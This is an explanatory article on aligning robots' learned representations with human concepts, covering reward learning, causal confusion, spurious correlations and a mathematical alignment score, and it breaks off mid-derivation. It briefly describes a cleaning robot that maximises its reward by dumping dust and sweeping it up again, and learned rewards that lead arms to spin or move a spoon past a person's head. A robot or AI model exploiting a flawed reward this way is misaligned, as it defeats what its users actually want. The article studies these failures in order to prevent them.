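# Aligning robots' learned representations with human concepts

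## What is a robot's representation, and how can it differ from a person's?

Representation alignment is the problem of getting a robot to judge a task by the same criteria as the person it works for. The usual example is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a desk. The person cares about how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to a laptop, and how high above the desk it travels, since a spill from low down does less damage. The robot has joint angles, camera images and whatever the person has shown it. It reduces these to the quantities it uses to choose its actions, and those quantities are its representation of the task. If they don't include distance to the laptop, the robot can hold the mug level and still carry it over the keyboard.

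The example goes back at least to *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), which describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until the person steps in. The paper represents each of the person's concerns as a number: the distance from the robot's hand to the table, how upright the cup is, and the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, up to 0.3 metres. Because that last distance is horizontal, a cup half a metre directly above the laptop counts as being at the laptop, whereas straight-line distance would have let the robot pass overhead. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses nearly the same list, with distance to the person added.

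### State, observation and representation

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines the main terms. The *state* is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, which neither the robot nor the person has access to. The robot gets *observations* from its sensors (joint angles, colour-and-depth images, estimated object positions), and the person gets them from eyes and ears. A single observation can miss things, such as a laptop hidden behind the arm, so both rely on the history of what they have observed so far. A *feature* is a function that turns such a history into one number, like the tilt of the mug. A *reward function* scores states by how much the person wants them. A *policy* gives the action to take, or a probability for each possible action, based on what the agent has observed.

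A *representation*, written φ, is the function that turns the history of observations into the quantities that the reward function or the policy uses. The person's is φ_H and the robot's is φ_R. Bobu and colleagues draw on findings in psychology and neuroscience that people judge a task using a compact summary of what is relevant to it, rather than everything they see. For example, someone deciding whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape will look around both, form a rough three-dimensional model of each, and compare the models. In the mug task, φ_H would be roughly three numbers: tilt, distance to the laptop, and height. This list is approximate because nobody can read φ_H out of a person's head. Treating a person's sense of a task as a fixed list of quantities is also quite a strong modelling assumption.

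The terms "representation alignment problem" and "representation misalignment" are recent. Bobu and Peng used both in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, a workshop paper of May 2022, and again with colleagues in a second workshop paper of the same title that year. The 2024 paper, which began as a 2023 preprint and was presented at the HRI conference on human-robot interaction, defines the problem mathematically and lists four desiderata for a solution. "Human-robot representation alignment" can also refer to a different task, as in *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which matches the visual features a network computes from videos of human bodies with those it computes from videos of robots.

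### How robots learn from what people do

Imitation learning copies the person's policy. The person demonstrates the task, perhaps by moving the robot's arm by hand, and the robot learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. The robot doesn't need a model of why the person acted as they did, but it copies their mistakes as well as their skill, and it copes badly when the surroundings change. Reward learning tries to infer the reasons for the person's behaviour. The robot uses that behaviour as evidence to estimate the person's reward function, then plans behaviour that scores well on it. This should carry over better to new situations, but it requires a model of how people's preferences produce their behaviour.

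Two such models are standard. Both commonly take the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Write τ for a trajectory (the whole path of the arm from start to finish), Φ(τ) for the feature values added up along it, and θ for the list of weights. The reward of the trajectory is then

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ)

and a large negative weight on tilt means that the person minds tilt a great deal.

For demonstrations, the usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model:

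p(τ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(τ))

The probability that the person demonstrates a given trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, so slightly worse trajectories are a little less likely, and terrible ones are rare but possible. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the best-known version of this model for reward learning. Many authors multiply the reward by a factor β, which represents how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks trajectories at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best one.

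Comparisons are easier on the person. The robot shows two trajectories, A and B, and the person picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The person's predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 1, the person picks the better path about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to short clips of behaviour and compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win.

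*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that comparisons and demonstrations fit the same model, in which the person chooses an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. A comparison offers two options, whereas a demonstration implicitly offers every trajectory the person could have produced, so a demonstration can rule out far more reward functions at once. It is also riskier evidence, because the robot has to guess which trajectories those were. If the person could not physically steer the arm around the back of the laptop, a robot that assumes they could will wrongly conclude that they rejected that path.

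People don't follow the Boltzmann model exactly, and the value of β matters in practice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that setting β too high is especially harmful because the robot then mistakes slips for preferences. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, because someone guiding the arm may watch the laptop closely and forget about another feature. These refinements address noisy or inattentive teaching but not missing features, since every version of the model computes the reward from whatever features the robot has.

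### One choice, two readings

The person acts and judges through φ_H. The robot takes in the same demonstration or the same answer and interprets it as if φ_R had produced it. Bobu and colleagues make this point in general terms, and an invented case with small numbers shows how badly it can go. Suppose the robot offers the person two ways of bringing the mug, with these totals along each path:

| | Straight path | Detour |
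|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness to the laptop | 3 | 0 |
| Height above the table | 1 | 2 |

The person dislikes all three equally, with a weight of −1 on each. The straight path scores −4 and the detour −2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the person picks the detour about 88% of the time.

If the robot's representation contains only tilt and height, then only height can explain the choice, because tilt is the same on both paths. The detour is the higher path, so the weight on height that best fits an 88% preference for it is +2, although the true weight is −1. The robot infers that this person likes their coffee carried high. It will lift the mug as far as it can, and it still has no reason to keep away from the laptop. More comparisons of the same sort only increase its confidence in the wrong preference.

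Comparisons at a desk without a laptop would move the weight in the opposite direction, because there the person picks the lower path 73% of the time for the same difference in height. If the robot learns from equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, the best single weight is about +0.3, which is close to indifference about height and wrong at both desks. No weight on the features the robot has can fit both sets of answers.

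Imitation learning has the same problem, even without a reward function. The robot's policy chooses actions given φ_R. If φ_R omits the laptop, the policy receives the same input for a desk with a laptop in the way as for a desk without one, so it must respond to both in the same way. Suppose the person swung wide around the laptop at one desk and went straight across the other. The robot will then learn some blend of the two. Depending on how the learning method handles conflicting examples, it might swing wide half the time or swing half as wide every time.

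The mug example differs from the situation that Merker and colleagues study, in which the robot tracks distance to the person but the demonstrations give little information about how much that distance matters. Their robot can learn the weight to give distance from better-aimed questions. In the mug example, somebody must add the missing feature before the robot can learn a weight for it.

### Explicit and implicit representations

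How easily people can notice such a gap depends on the form of φ_R. An explicit representation has structure that somebody built in. It may be a *feature set*, which is a list of separately defined and usually named features like the ones above, or a graph, with objects such as "mug" and "table" as nodes and relations such as "on top of" as links. An engineer can read through either one and see that there is no laptop. The drawback is that the designers have to anticipate everything a user might care about in every kitchen and office the robot will enter, which is impossible.

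With an implicit representation, the designer doesn't list features. Instead, they train a neural network end to end, with camera images as input and actions or rewards as output, and rely on training to determine which information matters. Bobu and colleagues treat this as the case where φ_R is the identity function, meaning the robot's representation is its observations. If the camera can see the laptop, the laptop is somewhere in the pixels, but nothing singles it out from the wood grain of the desk or the colour of the mug. The network can tie good behaviour to any of these if they happened to go together in training. An *embedding* is more compact, a vector of modest length that a network computes from the observations. Like a feature set, it is a list of numbers, but the network learns all the entries jointly, and any single entry need not correspond to anything a person could name.

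### Three ways a representation can be wrong

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper on repairing feature sets through language, sorts the errors into types. A representation can be *incomplete*, as in the example above, where the person cares about the laptop but φ_R has no feature for it.

A robot's representation may be *over-specified*, tracking things the person ignores. In the paper's coffee task, the table holds a wooden bowl that is irrelevant to the person. A feature for distance to the bowl would do no harm if the robot learned to give it zero weight, but a handful of demonstrations can't guarantee that. If the person's hand happened to pass far from the bowl each time, the robot may learn to avoid bowls, and it will keep doing so in the next kitchen, where the bowl sits somewhere else and the detour brings the mug closer to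 the edge of the table.

The representation may also be at the *wrong level of abstraction*. For example, the robot may track its distance to the laptop when the person wants to keep coffee away from all electronics. The robot would then fail to protect a phone left on the desk. A feature can also be too broad. In one scenario in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the robot must avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup but can ignore it while carrying a closed one. If the laptop feature doesn't account for whether the cup is closed, the robot will take unnecessary detours when it is.

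These categories overlap. The travel-mug robot's representation could also be called incomplete, since it has no feature for the lid, and the same goes for the phone. The labels are useful mainly because they suggest different repairs: adding a feature, dropping one, or changing the scope of an existing one.

The scheme also has no obvious place for a feature that has the right name and scope but computes the wrong number. Bobu and Peng had raised this problem in 2022, noting that a robot may capture an aspect the person cares about, "but poorly", because it learned the feature from too little data. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a person teaches the laptop feature by repeatedly guiding the robot's hand away from the laptop, and a small network generalises from those movements. If the laptop always stays in one spot, the robot may learn to avoid that patch of desk instead of the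 laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) therefore instructs people to move the laptop between guided movements whenever its position at test time will be new. The 2020 experiments used 40 guided movements for a laptop that changes position, twice as many as for one that stays put.

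## Why do learned representations diverge from what people care about?

Learned representations can diverge from what people care about when the training data are ambiguous and the learner relies on something irrelevant that predicted well in training. For example, if a laptop stays in one spot throughout teaching, a robot may reasonably learn to avoid that patch of desk rather than the laptop. Misalignment can also begin before anyone teaches the robot. The designer may leave out a feature that matters, or train the representation on an objective, such as compressing camera images, that has little to do with what people value.

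### Features that nobody listed

When φ_R leaves out something the person cares about, like the laptop in the mug example, the person's reward is not *realisable* for that robot, meaning that no reward the robot can express will match it. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose only feature is the amount of dust it collects. The robot maximises its reward by dumping the dust back on the floor and sweeping it up again. A feature for dust that the robot drops would rule this out, but only if somebody thinks to include it.

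In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a missing feature in a simulation where a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. They trained a neural network to predict preferences generated from a known reward function, which accounts for food in the mouth and food on the floor. When the network couldn't observe the food, an arm trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and its success rate was 4%. With the food features restored, the success rate was 97% in this set of runs, though only 60% in the study's main experiment.

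The missing features mattered to the reward model but hardly at all to the policy. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded 99% of the time. An arm can feed someone without tracking the food, as long as the reward used to score its behaviour takes the food into account. Without those features, the learned reward put extra weight on a joint angle and two components of the arm's action, none of which affect the true reward. In the mug example, height similarly absorbed the effect of the missing laptop.

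### Data that fit more than one reward

A complete list of features doesn't determine how much each one matters. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so many reasons could explain the choice. Demonstrations contain more information, but they have gaps where the teacher wasn't paying attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show that if the person wasn't attending to the distance from the laptop, every possible weight on that distance makes the demonstrations equally likely, so the robot can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just busy with the cup.

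Features that always occur together create an ambiguity even when the teacher is perfectly attentive. Let *a* be 1 when the mug is near the laptop and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 when it is near the table's edge. In the kitchen where the person teaches the robot, the laptop always sits at the edge, so *a* and *b* are always equal. The robot learns a score for how much the person objects to the mug's position:

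score = w_a·a + w_b·b

Suppose the data show an objection of 1 at the laptop's corner and 0 everywhere else. Because a = b in these data, the formula reduces to (w_a + w_b)·a, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. In a new kitchen, the laptop is in the middle of the table. Beside it, a = 1 and b = 0, so the score is w_a.

| w_a | w_b | Score in the old kitchen (a = 1, b = 1) | Score in the new kitchen (a = 1, b = 0) |
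|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With non-negative weights, the new score can be anything from 0 to 1. If the method allows negative weights, the score can be any number. For example, weights of −2 and 3 fit the old kitchen perfectly but would draw the mug towards the laptop. Testing on fresh data from the old kitchen wouldn't help, because every row of the table would pass.

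The choice of weights then usually depends on a technical detail of the learning method. Many methods favour small weights, for instance by minimising the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.5 each. If the laptop was the person's only concern, the robot would treat it as half as important as it is. If an engineer then changes the units of *b* so that its value near the edge is 2 instead of 1, the same rule gives w_a = 0.2 and w_b = 0.4. The score beside the laptop drops to 0.2, even though the person's view of laptops hasn't changed.

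### Irrelevant inputs that predict well

A *spurious correlation* is a link between an irrelevant feature and good behaviour that holds in training but not elsewhere. Neural networks that work from images have a huge number of candidate features, and the irrelevant ones may be easier to learn than the relevant ones. A network can learn the irrelevant ones even when the training reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right and ignore the coin.

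*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the best-known study of this problem in imitation learning. It opens with the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking better than a pedestrian does. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake. If the images had left out the dashboard, the network would have had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

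The shortcut of repeating the previous action looks so good in training because the action rarely changes from one frame to the next. Suppose a ten-minute drive is recorded at ten frames a second, which gives 6,000 frames. If the driver brakes twenty times, the action changes at only forty of them, when braking starts or stops. The shortcut is therefore right on 99.3% of frames, even though it will never start braking.

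De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tested this on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. For the games, they printed it as a small digit in the corner of the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the extra input approached the expert's performance. The others needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, the network with the digit predicted the expert's moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

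Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a driving network in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding a record of the car's recent path improved the network's predictions on held-out data. But when the network drove, the car covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

Statistics alone couldn't identify the irrelevant input. In MountainCar, the two relevant inputs shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant one shared 0.65. Once the researchers accounted for the previous time step, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so none of them would have appeared to matter in a standard test. The researchers instead trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and used the resulting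 rewards to work out which inputs to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes.

### Does extra input still hurt?

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 experiments added the irrelevant input deliberately. It studies a more natural version, the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that sees several recent observations can infer the previous action from them and repeat it.

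Newer policies seem to fail somewhat differently. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured copying by running policies in simulation and checking how well a small network could predict each action from the one before. Older policies, which output a single best guess, were more predictable than the expert, which fits the copycat account. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert, but they still got worse when given a longer history. Copying is only one possible reason for this, because a long history also contains other irrelevant patterns that a policy can pick up (*BPP*, 2026).

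Long histories do not always hurt performance. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data. On a simple lifting task, long histories did no harm at any of the data sizes tested. On two harder tasks, they hurt performance when demonstrations were scarce, but much less with four times as many. One common network design failed badly with long histories, and Agarwal's team suggests that this could explain why Torne and colleagues were pessimistic about them. Agarwal's team guesses that the remaining failures come from overfitting, and adds that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

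Extra input can make a policy worse, depending on the architecture and the data. These newer experiments test each policy on the task it was trained for, so they provide little evidence about correlations that hold in one kitchen but fail in the next.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Reward learning adds a complication because the robot searches for the behaviour that scores highest. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: Reacher (moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target), the feeding task, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they mixed varying amounts of random action into an expert policy. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, and they used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs. They trained a network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then used a standard algorithm to optimise a policy for it.

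| Task | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences very well, but the policies trained on them mostly failed. In Reacher, the failed policy earned 45 points under the learned reward, against 3 for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation wasn't to blame. The training data contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward, and the policy folded up the arm and spun it. The arm reached speeds that were rare in the training data, so nothing there corrected the reward model's error. The accuracy test couldn't reveal this error because its trajectories came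 from the same source as the training data.

In the feeding task, the robot misused a relevant feature. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth is as good a guide as the distance. The network learned the signed difference, so it scored moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head higher than feeding them. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved results on Reacher but didn't help here.

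Itch scratching was harder still, and learning failed even with no irrelevant inputs, error-free preferences and larger networks. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one feature indicating whether a proper scratch had taken place. The network could already have computed this feature from its inputs, which included the tool's position and force at the current and previous steps, so having the information in φ_R isn't enough if the learner can't combine it.

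More recent experiments by Hwang and colleagues reproduce the *a* and *b* problem almost exactly. Their simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always has the same colour. For picking up a cube, a standard reward model was 98% accurate with the training colours and 54% accurate when the colours were swapped. When it worked from camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it favoured the smaller cube about five times out of six. When the model received size and colour directly, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy at pushing only from 100% to 99%. A perfect correlation in training therefore doesn't determine which feature the model learns, and sometimes it learns the right one. All of these experiments were in simulation, and a program generated the preferences.

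### Objectives that reward something else

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task that needs no human labels, such as reconstructing an image from a short list of numbers or predicting the next frame of a video. That list becomes the robot's representation. Bobu and colleagues observe that this moves the human effort into designing a good proxy task. A proxy can easily fail to capture what people care about.

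Some representations are trained by reconstructing images. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the visible coffee in a mug might cover 16 pixels and the desk 8,192. If the objective is the squared error summed over pixels, getting the desk's colour wrong adds 512 times as much to the total as getting the coffee's colour wrong by the same amount. When the representation is too small to hold everything, whether the mug is full is among the details it can lose with the least added error, though a person carrying the mug would consider it one of the most important.

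Training a network to predict motion introduces a different bias. The network has to represent the robot's arm because the arm moves in nearly every frame. But the laptop sits still, and a mug passing over it has no physical effect unless something spills. If nothing spilled in the training videos, the network can predict the motion just as well without representing the distance between the mug and the laptop. The person cares about that distance because the mug might spill, which the videos don't show.

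Proxy objectives also preserve information that nobody needs. De Haan and colleagues trained a network to compress each Atari screen into 30 or 50 numbers and reconstruct the screen from them. In Pong, the numbers captured the ball and paddles, but also the planted digit, because it was part of the picture. Policies that used the compressed screens performed somewhat worse than policies trained directly on images, and the digit caused a large further drop. The researchers needed the game's rewards, which reconstruction had not used, to separate the useful numbers from the useless ones.

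### When more data helps

Small datasets do not explain all these failures. In the kitchen example, whether more data would help depends entirely on which data the robot gets. A million more trips around the old kitchen would still only show that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the robot asks someone to choose between two paths in the new kitchen, one beside the laptop and one clear of both hazards. By the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who minds only the laptop (w_a = 1) picks the clear path 73% of the time, and someone who minds only the edge (w_a = 0) picks at random. Starting from even odds, it takes an average of about 27 answers to make one explanation twenty times as likely as the other. If the robot collects comparisons at random and only one in a hundred separates the two features, it needs about 2,700 answers.

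The experiments mostly support this explanation. Tien and colleagues found that 67 times as many comparisons raised the success rate for feeding from 6% to 60% but left itch scratching at 1%. More data repaired the learned reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, but its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. For cube picking with swapped colours, Hwang and colleagues found that increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised a standard model's accuracy from 57% to 69%. Part of that gain may have come from a second task in the training set, in which the larger cube had the opposite colour. Their own method, which also used a stated reason for each comparison ("the cube is larger"), reached 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task.

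Robot policies sometimes perform better when trained on less data. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion tended to occur with a particular background colour. The researchers removed demonstrations that reinforced this correlation, mainly horizontal pulls against a white background. A policy trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 84% of the time.

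But breaking the correlation may not be enough. Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons from the policy's own behaviour, which should expose the situations where the learned reward is wrong. After 50 rounds, the policies still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, so it isn't strong evidence against the approach, but it suggests that repairing a bad reward can take more than training on comparisons that expose its errors.

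Collecting targeted data also requires knowing what to target. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* can only ask about features it already has. Someone who suspects that a robot has confused a laptop with the table's edge can easily move the laptop away from the edge. But if the robot has learned to associate good behaviour with the table's wood grain, people may not think to change the table.

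## How can alignment be defined mathematically?

Moving the laptop tests for one specific confusion. To compare two whole representations, or to train a robot towards a better one, researchers need a score for how closely the robot's representation, φ_R, matches the human's, φ_H. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the 2024 paper, proposes one. It lists four *desiderata*, properties that a robot's representation should have, and then gives a formula to capture them.

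### Four desiderata

A representation should be *complete* (D1), meaning it captures every aspect of the task that matters to the person. The cleaning robot that dumps dust to sweep it up again lacks such a representation. Suppose its only feature is the weight of dust it has collected. Sweeping up a kilogram once and sweeping up the same half-kilogram twice give the same feature value, so any reward the robot can express is equal for both. Adding a feature for dropped dust could fix this, but more careful teaching couldn't. Bobu and colleagues also suggest a feature for whether the robot has covered the whole house. With a complete representation, the robot can express the person's true reward, though it still has to learn it.

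A representation should also be *minimal* (D2), leaving out whatever the person ignores. Every irrelevant input is another possible explanation for the person's behaviour. For example, a robot could mistake the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes for the reason the driver brakes. Enough varied data would rule out the wrong explanations, but Bobu and colleagues argue that robotics can't rely on having it, because robot data that cover the full complexity of the world are hard to collect.

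The person's representation should be *easy to recover* from the robot's (D3), so that teaching takes as little of the person's time as possible. With unlimited time, a person could demonstrate every task in every environment, or write a reward that mentions everything any user might care about, and a large enough network could fit the result. Nobody has that much time, so the information must be in a form the robot can use after a little teaching. The simulated itch-scratching arm, for instance, had all the information it needed but learned much better with a ready-made feature for a scratch.

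Finally, a representation should be *interpretable* (D4). Bobu and colleagues give ethical, legal, safety and usability reasons for this, and they want designers to consider interpretability from the start instead of adding explanations to a finished system. For example, a person who can see that φ_R leaves out the laptop can object before the robot spills coffee on it.

Completeness and minimality conflict. A raw camera image leaves out very little, while a single number for tilt includes nothing irrelevant. Designers face this trade-off even without Bobu and colleagues' formula. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), for example, derives a set of measurable outcomes from a written task description and keeps a "causally representative" subset that is easy to measure as the terms of a linear reward.

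### The alignment score

Bobu and colleagues define the best robot representation as the one that maximises a score, ψ:

φ_R* = arg max over φ_R of ψ(φ_R, φ_H)

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

Here, s is a sequence of states, o_R is what the robot observes during it, and o_H is what the person observes. The robot represents the scene as a list of numbers, φ_R(o_R), and the person's list is φ_H(o_H). The two lists may have different lengths and units, so the formula can't subtract one from the other.

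The matrix F turns the robot's list into one as long as the person's, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the robot's entries. For example, a robot might track the heights of the mug and the table above the floor, while the person cares about the height of the mug above the table. Weights of 1 and −1 give the person's feature exactly. The same F has to work in every state. It has no constant term, so a robot that tracks closeness to the laptop (say, 0.3 metres minus the distance) would need an extra entry that always equals 1 before F could recover the distance.

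The double bars with the small 2 stand for subtracting the lists entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. The formula does this for every sequence of states, adds the results, and uses whichever F makes the total, called the *recovery error*, smallest. This error penalizes incomplete representations, because if φ_R contains nothing about the laptop, no F can produce the distance to it and the error stays large.

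The sum covers all states, including situations that nobody has demonstrated. It therefore counts in full the rare joint speeds at which Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward failed. Those speeds would barely affect an error measured on the training data.

The last part of the formula encourages minimality. dim(Φ_R) is the number of entries in the robot's list, and λ is the penalty per entry, which the designer chooses. Counting entries is a fairly rough way to measure irrelevance, and other definitions handle it differently. Both parts have a minus sign, so ψ is at most zero and higher scores are better.

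*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) offers a general framework for comparing the representations of two systems. It distinguishes three aims: measuring how well the representations align, bridging them by finding a shared space, and increasing their alignment. Bobu and colleagues' definition involves all three, since ψ measures alignment, F bridges the robot's space to the person's, and choosing φ_R to maximise ψ increases alignment.

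### Why the map is linear

Bobu and colleagues start from a function f that could translate φ_R into φ_H, with no restriction on its form. If the robot could ask the person for the value of φ_H in particular scenes, it could fit a neural network to pairs of its own observations and the person's answers. But a very flexible function can fit a handful of answers perfectly and still be wrong about the next scene. Measures from learning theory, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity, quantify this flexibility by describing how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The more patterns the class can fit, the more data the learner needs.

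They therefore restrict f to linear maps, citing empirical work that treats linear maps as a good proxy for simple ones. For similar reasons, researchers fit a linear model, called a *linear probe*, to the activations of a frozen network to test whether a quantity is easy to read from them.

A linear map and a short feature list both reduce how much a person must teach the robot, and the saving can be large. With three robot features and three human ones, a linear F has nine numbers to fit, while a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units has 451. If the person could report φ_H exactly, three suitably different scenes would determine F, and a robot with d features would need d scenes. People can't report φ_H exactly, so a real robot would need more.

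Interpretability has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that it comes "almost for free" once the person's representation is easy to recover. A robot with a good estimate of F can show the person a series of scenes, each labelled with its current translation, such as "mug upright, 10 centimetres from the laptop". The person can then see what the robot takes into account and where it is mistaken. The designer still has to present the translation in a form people can follow, perhaps language or pictures. The argument also assumes that the robot has a good estimate of F, which it can't get without information from people about φ_H.

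The formula as written covers one person and one task. For several tasks, Bobu and colleagues let φ_H include whatever matters across the whole set, so what counts as irrelevant depends on the set. For example, a robot that carries coffee can ignore the wooden bowl on the table unless it also serves soup. They also sketch an extension to several people, in which the robot aligns with each person's representation separately, with a combined representation, or with a combined one that it then adapts to each person.

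### A worked example

Suppose the person judges the mug task by two things. Let x₁ be +1 when the mug is upright and −1 when it is tipped, and let x₂ be +1 when the mug is clear of the laptop and −1 when it is above the laptop. Then φ_H = (x₁, x₂), and there are four states, one for each combination. The table gives the scores of six possible robot representations with λ = 0.1, along with the error that would remain if f could be any function.

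| Robot's representation | Recovery error, linear map | Error, any map | Dimensions | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 | 1 | −4.1 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 4 | 0 | 1 | −4.1 |
| (x₁, x₁x₂) | 4 | 0 | 2 | −4.2 |
| (x₁, x₂) and 98 irrelevant dimensions | 0 | 0 | 100 | −10 |

A robot that has the person's two features makes no error and loses 0.1 for each feature. Its score of −0.2 is the highest any representation can get here.

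With x₁ alone, the robot can tell whether the mug is upright but has no information about the laptop. For either value of x₁, x₂ is +1 in one state and −1 in the other, so the best guess for x₂ is 0. That guess is off by 1 in each of the four states, for a total error of 4.

The pair (x₁, x₁x₂) contains all the information, since multiplying its entries gives x₁²x₂, which equals x₂ because x₁² is always 1. But multiplication isn't linear, and a linear map can only estimate x₂ as a·x₁ + b·x₁x₂ for some weights a and b. The squared error, summed over the four states, is 4a² + 4b² + 4, since the cross terms cancel. Its smallest value is 4, at a = b = 0, so the best linear map gives both entries zero weight. The pair scores slightly worse than x₁ alone because the score includes a penalty for the extra dimension, which doesn't help a linear map estimate x₂.

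The linear restriction also supports minimality, as the single number x₁ + 2x₂ shows. This number takes a different value in each of the four states (−3, −1, 1 and 3), so a lookup table could recover both of the person's features from it. If the formula allowed any map, this number would score −0.1 and beat the person's own representation. A designer could then pack a long list of features into one number and avoid nearly all of the dimension penalty, but this gains nothing when the map must be linear.

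Neither entry in the embedding (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) corresponds to anything a person would naturally name. Its score is still −0.2, because half the sum of the entries is x₁ and half their difference is x₂. An embedding can therefore reach the highest possible score even if its individual dimensions are meaningless to people. For Bobu and colleagues' argument about interpretability to hold, the translation must be understandable, but the individual dimensions don't need names.

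The representation with 98 irrelevant dimensions scores lowest, although it makes no error. It even scores below a representation with no dimensions, which would miss both features by 1 in every state and score −8. This ranking depends on λ, because an extra dimension raises the score only if it cuts the recovery error by more than λ. In this example, x₂ cuts the error by 4, far more than the λ of 0.1. If λ were above 4, the best choice would be to represent nothing. If λ were 0.0001, the value that Bobu and colleagues use in their plots, the 98 irrelevant dimensions would lower the score by less than 0.01 in total, and the long representation would score much higher than x₁ alone.

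A raw colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is far longer, at 49,152 numbers, and its length penalty would be about 4,915 at λ = 0.1 and 4.9 at λ = 0.0001. A robot that uses its camera image as its representation would also have a large recovery error in most tasks, because a fixed weighted sum of pixel values generally can't give the distance between a mug and a laptop that may be anywhere on the desk.

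### From recovery error to reward error

The definition compares representations, but people care about what the robot does. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of their features, a short derivation connects the two. Write the person's reward as r_H = w·φ_H, where w is the list of weights. Let e(s) be what the best F gets wrong in state s:

e(s) = Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)

Now give the robot the reward r_R = w·(Fᵀφ_R), which applies the person's weights to the translated features. This is also a weighted sum of the robot's own features, with weights Fw, so the robot can express it. Subtracting the two rewards leaves r_R − r_H = w·e(s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so

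|r_R(s) − r_H(s)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖e(s)‖

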